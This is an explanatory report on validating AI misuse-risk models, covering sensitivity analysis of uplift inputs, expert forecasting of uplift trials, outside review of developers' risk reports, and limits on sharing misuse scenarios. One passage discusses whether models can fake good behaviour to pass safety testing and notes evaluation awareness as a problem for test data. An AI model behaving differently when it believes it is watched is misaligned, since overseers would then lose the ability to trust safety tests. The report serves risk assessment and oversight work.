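Engineers can check a flood model against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models can't be tested this way, because the catastrophes they are meant to predict haven't happened and records of near misses are poor. In the worked example, a successful attack occurs on average once every 46 years without the assistant and once every 26 years with the safeguarded assistant. The assistant therefore lowers the chance of a year with no successful attack from 98% to 96%. A conventional statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting this difference would need roughly 580 years of records.

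Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe proposed checking a model's internal behaviour instead. One method is sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when an input changes. The table shows the effect of halving and doubling each input in the worked example, where uplift is 1.71. The floor of zero still applies.

| Input | Uplift if halved | Uplift if doubled |
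|---|---|---|
| Attempts, a | 0.85 | 3.41 |
| Length of every attempt, T | 0.43 | 6.83 |
| Damage, D | 0.85 | 3.41 |
| p_none | 2.80 | 0 |
| p_pre | 0 | 5.61 |
| Requests per day, Q | 3.42 | 0 |
| Evasion time, E(r) | 3.42 | 0 |

The length of attempts has the largest effect, though it is one of the inputs with the least evidence. Doubling p_pre has a larger effect than halving the evasion time, so a developer that has already run a good red-team test would probably learn more from another uplift trial than from more red-teaming. The table treats every input as equally uncertain, which makes the estimates of a and D look more reliable than they are. A red team might know the evasion time to within a factor of two, but experts could easily be wrong about the number of attempts by a factor of ten.

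Workshop participants also suggested checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. A stable order would show that the model is consistent, but not that it is correct, since the experts could share a false assumption. Agreement between models with different structures is better evidence. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give very different totals and still be useful if both rank the same safeguard as most effective.

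Researchers could also partially validate a model by testing one component against an experiment. For example, they could ask the experts who supply p_none and p_pre to predict the result of an uplift trial before it starts, then compare the predictions with the result. The forecasts that accompanied Hong and colleagues' trial were in effect such a test, and the forecasters did badly. A developer could use such errors to correct the same experts' later estimates. Nobody can run a similar experiment for D, and an experiment on T would have to recruit people with the motives of real attackers.

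Assumptions can also become outdated. Clymer and colleagues claimed that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and after release. To support this, they cited a 2024 study and argued that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. By 2026, the workshop's participants listed models' awareness of being evaluated among the problems with test data. They therefore recommended recording the evidence and confidence behind every assumption. They also thought developers should review a model on fixed dates and also whenever something relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack.

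Some participants thought developers should produce at least the basic risk model, and outside evaluators should challenge it using their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer shouldn't also audit it. Some published risk arguments already receive outside review. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on the risks of automated AI research in Anthropic's February report. It published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated one.

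Reviewing a misuse model would be harder, because detailed scenarios and input values could help attackers. Many workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. Some thought a model's structure would often be more useful to outsiders than its exact values. Someone who knew the structure could try their own values for a, T and D and see which would push the risk above the threshold, without learning what the developer had assumed.
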